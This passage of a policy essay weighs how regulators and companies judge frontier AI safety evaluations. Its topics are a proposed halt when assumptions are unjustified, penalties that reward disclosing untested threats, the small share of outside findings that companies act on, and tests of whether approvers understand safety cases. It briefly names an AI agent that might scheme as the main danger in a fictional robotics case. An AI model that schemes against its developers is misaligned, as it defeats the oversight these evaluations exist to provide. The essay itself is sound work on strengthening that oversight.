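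Many developers also don't give the numbers that a break-even calculation needs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. If a developer calls its tolerable risk "low" and its assessed risk "very low", nobody can subtract one from the other to find how much risk the excluded threats could add before the total exceeds the tolerable level.

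### Should development halt when an assumption can't be justified?

Regulators could take a stricter approach and adopt Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to halt development when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its evaluations. Outside experts would judge the justifications, and development of a high-risk system would stop unless they thought the assumptions held with very high probability. The argument for halting has four premises, the last two of which Barnett and Thiergart leave largely implicit:

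1. People can infer safety from failed tests only by assuming that the threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation were adequate.
2. If nobody has justified those assumptions, the results support no conclusion beyond the tests themselves.
3. The developer of a high-risk system has to show that it is safe, and critics don't have to show that it is dangerous.
4. The developer has no other adequate evidence of safety.

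The first premise is sound, at least for safety arguments based on inability. The second is too strong, because even weak evidence can lower the risk somewhat.

Suppose the three assumptions are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is then about 14%. If the assessed risk is 2 in 10,000 when all three are true and 30 in 10,000 when any is false, the overall risk is $0.86 \times 2 + 0.14 \times 30$, or about 6 in 10,000. This is below the invoice company's limit of 10 in 10,000. A false assumption removes a reason to think the system is safe, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

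Whether to accept the third premise depends on the stakes. The premise is reasonable for a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, and regulators already put the burden of proof on the makers of new medicines. But it would be excessive for a system whose failures people could notice and correct.

The fourth premise is sometimes false. A developer might have evidence that its protections would prevent harm even if the model had the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal covers safety cases that rely on evaluations, so such a developer could argue that the halting rule doesn't apply to it.

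Critics can also object that no powerful autonomous model could pass, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves see no way at present to justify several of the assumptions for one. The rule would then work as a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Supporters could reply that developers could get past the ban by justifying the assumptions, which gives them a strong reason to fund research that might do so. The rule would also leave room for systems whose main danger is misuse, because some of the assumptions are easier to justify for those systems.

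If a developer halts, people who would have benefited from the system have to wait, and developers outside the regulator's reach may carry on. But the developer can usually resume the work later, so there is good reason to halt when a severe, irreversible harm is a realistic possibility and the developer has no other protection against it. This reasoning doesn't justify halting for every weak assumption.

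Barnett and Thiergart think developers should keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative, but should not use them to argue that a system is safe. This restriction is easier to accept than the rest of the proposal, and a regulator could adopt it without the halting rule. A developer with unjustified assumptions would then have to find other evidence, restrict the system or explain why it should be allowed to take the risk.

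### Making it pay to disclose

If decision-makers penalise every declared exclusion, developers will stop declaring them. But ignoring exclusions lets developers get a clean result by testing very little.

Suppose a developer knows of a threat it hasn't tested. Let $T$ be the cost of testing it, $D$ the cost of declaring it untested, $F$ the penalty for hiding it and $q$ the chance that someone finds out. A developer that cares only about money will test the threat if testing is the cheapest option, and will at least prefer declaring to hiding if:

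$$T < D < qF$$

If a test costs $100,000 and declaring the exclusion would lose the developer $200,000 of business, the developer will test. If it can't test, it will declare the exclusion only if hiding it would cost more than $200,000 on average. The penalty therefore has to exceed $2 million if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only $400,000 if the chance is 50%, so inspections can replace much of the punishment. In practice the cost of testing, $T$, is higher than the price of the test, because a test might reveal a problem that delays the release.

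This supports the proposal to treat silent omissions more harshly than declared exclusions. A regulator could respond to a declared exclusion by withholding approval for whatever depends on the missing test, instead of imposing a fine. For example, a developer that hadn't tested its agent on photographed invoices could sell it only for typed ones.

It is difficult to decide which omissions to punish. BAE Systems deserves a severe penalty for concealing how many hazards it knew were still open. But punishing an evaluator who honestly failed to think of a threat would encourage everyone to protect themselves by declaring hundreds of trivial exclusions. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were already so long that readers couldn't tell the major hazards from the minor ones.

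A regulator could publish a standard list of threats and require developers to mark each one as tested, excluded or irrelevant. To hide a listed threat, a developer would then have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove than a deliberate omission. Developers would also have to report any unlisted threats they knew about or later discovered. These rules would still miss threats that nobody had thought of, as would any system of penalties.

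There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers benefit from candour. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons classifiers in its own report. The Next Web called this the most serious thing in the document and put it in a headline. Most outlets led instead with the higher misalignment rating, which Anthropic had also published voluntarily. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, found some of the disclosures alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His view of the company improved moderately, presuming that it wasn't silently omitting the worst.

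That presumption is a problem for an honest developer, because readers can't tell its complete list from a dishonest developer's partial one. Outside evaluators can help by checking for omissions, but they also have incentives. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what evaluators should disclose. Its choices may have been sensible, but a reader comparing two of the companies would have wanted to know what METR left out.

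More than 100 researchers and other signatories proposed standards of this kind in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would have full editorial control and could not accept payment that depended on their findings. Companies would let evaluators describe their access and encourage them to report disagreements with each other or with company staff. A decision-maker should look for these disagreements first, since they often concern the assumptions that matter most.

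### What companies do with outside findings

The most systematic evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), which covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. From 1,120 separate findings, the researchers picked out 211 that revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

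For 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some use of the findings in government policy in 40 of the 211 cases, but only one involved binding action.

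The 14% is a minimum for how often companies respond, because a company might have fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the people who found it. But a customer or regulator can't rely on a repair that nobody has documented, so for outside decision-makers many of these hazards are still open.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal arrangements for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on sectors such as food, drugs and transport. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

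Better access for evaluators would solve part of the problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should treat everything the developer did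 with it beforehand as excluded from the evaluation, unless the evaluators examined it.

Access helps a decision-maker only if evaluators use it to produce evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. QinetiQ was the Nimrod's official independent adviser, but its approval was worthless because it hadn't read the reports. Decision-makers should therefore ask what evaluators were allowed to see, what they examined, and what they concluded from it.

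### When the risk is low but a threshold may be crossed

Even a careful evaluator can give a decision-maker two conclusions that seem to conflict. In November 2026, for example, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but that the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed.

The two answers are compatible because they inform different decisions. The first is about whether the models were dangerous in July, and the second is about whether the company should already have been preparing for more dangerous ones. Someone who read only the first might postpone the precautions that the threshold is meant to trigger.

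The dispute also shows that a threshold needs a rule for uncertainty. According to Brinsa, much depended on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, and the estimates fell just short of that. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, there can be a substantial chance that the true figure is above it, even if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. "Not yet crossed" and "plausibly crossed" can then both fairly describe the same evidence.

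When a threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes sense to act if crossing it is plausible. A company that acts too soon takes some precautions before it needs them, but one that waits for proof may lose the time the warning was supposed to provide. The company should write this rule down before it has an estimate, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the interpretation that lets it continue.

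### Checking that the decision-maker understands

All of these methods assume that the person who approves a system understands the evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that a safety case still guarantees this. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now people work under more time pressure, and AI can generate a coherent document that nobody fully understands.

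One proposal is for decision-makers to write a short statement arguing that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these, decision-makers have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

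At the invoice company, an examiner might ask a manager what would happen to the risk if the bank stopped phoning suppliers. On the figures above, the excluded risk would rise to 40 in 10,000 and the total to 42, more than four times the limit. A manager who doesn't know that the risk depends on the bank's calls should not approve the agent.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The main danger was that the agent might scheme. They found that trying to explain the decision led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They noted that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which developers don't currently make available to customers.

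They have not yet tried their tests of understanding on anyone, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. A manager could also memorise the answers, or sign the statement as a formality. Using questions the manager hasn't seen would reduce that danger with little extra effort. Such questions would probably have been useful at the Nimrod handover in 2004, where QinetiQ's representative, according to Haddon-Cave, had not been adequately briefed.
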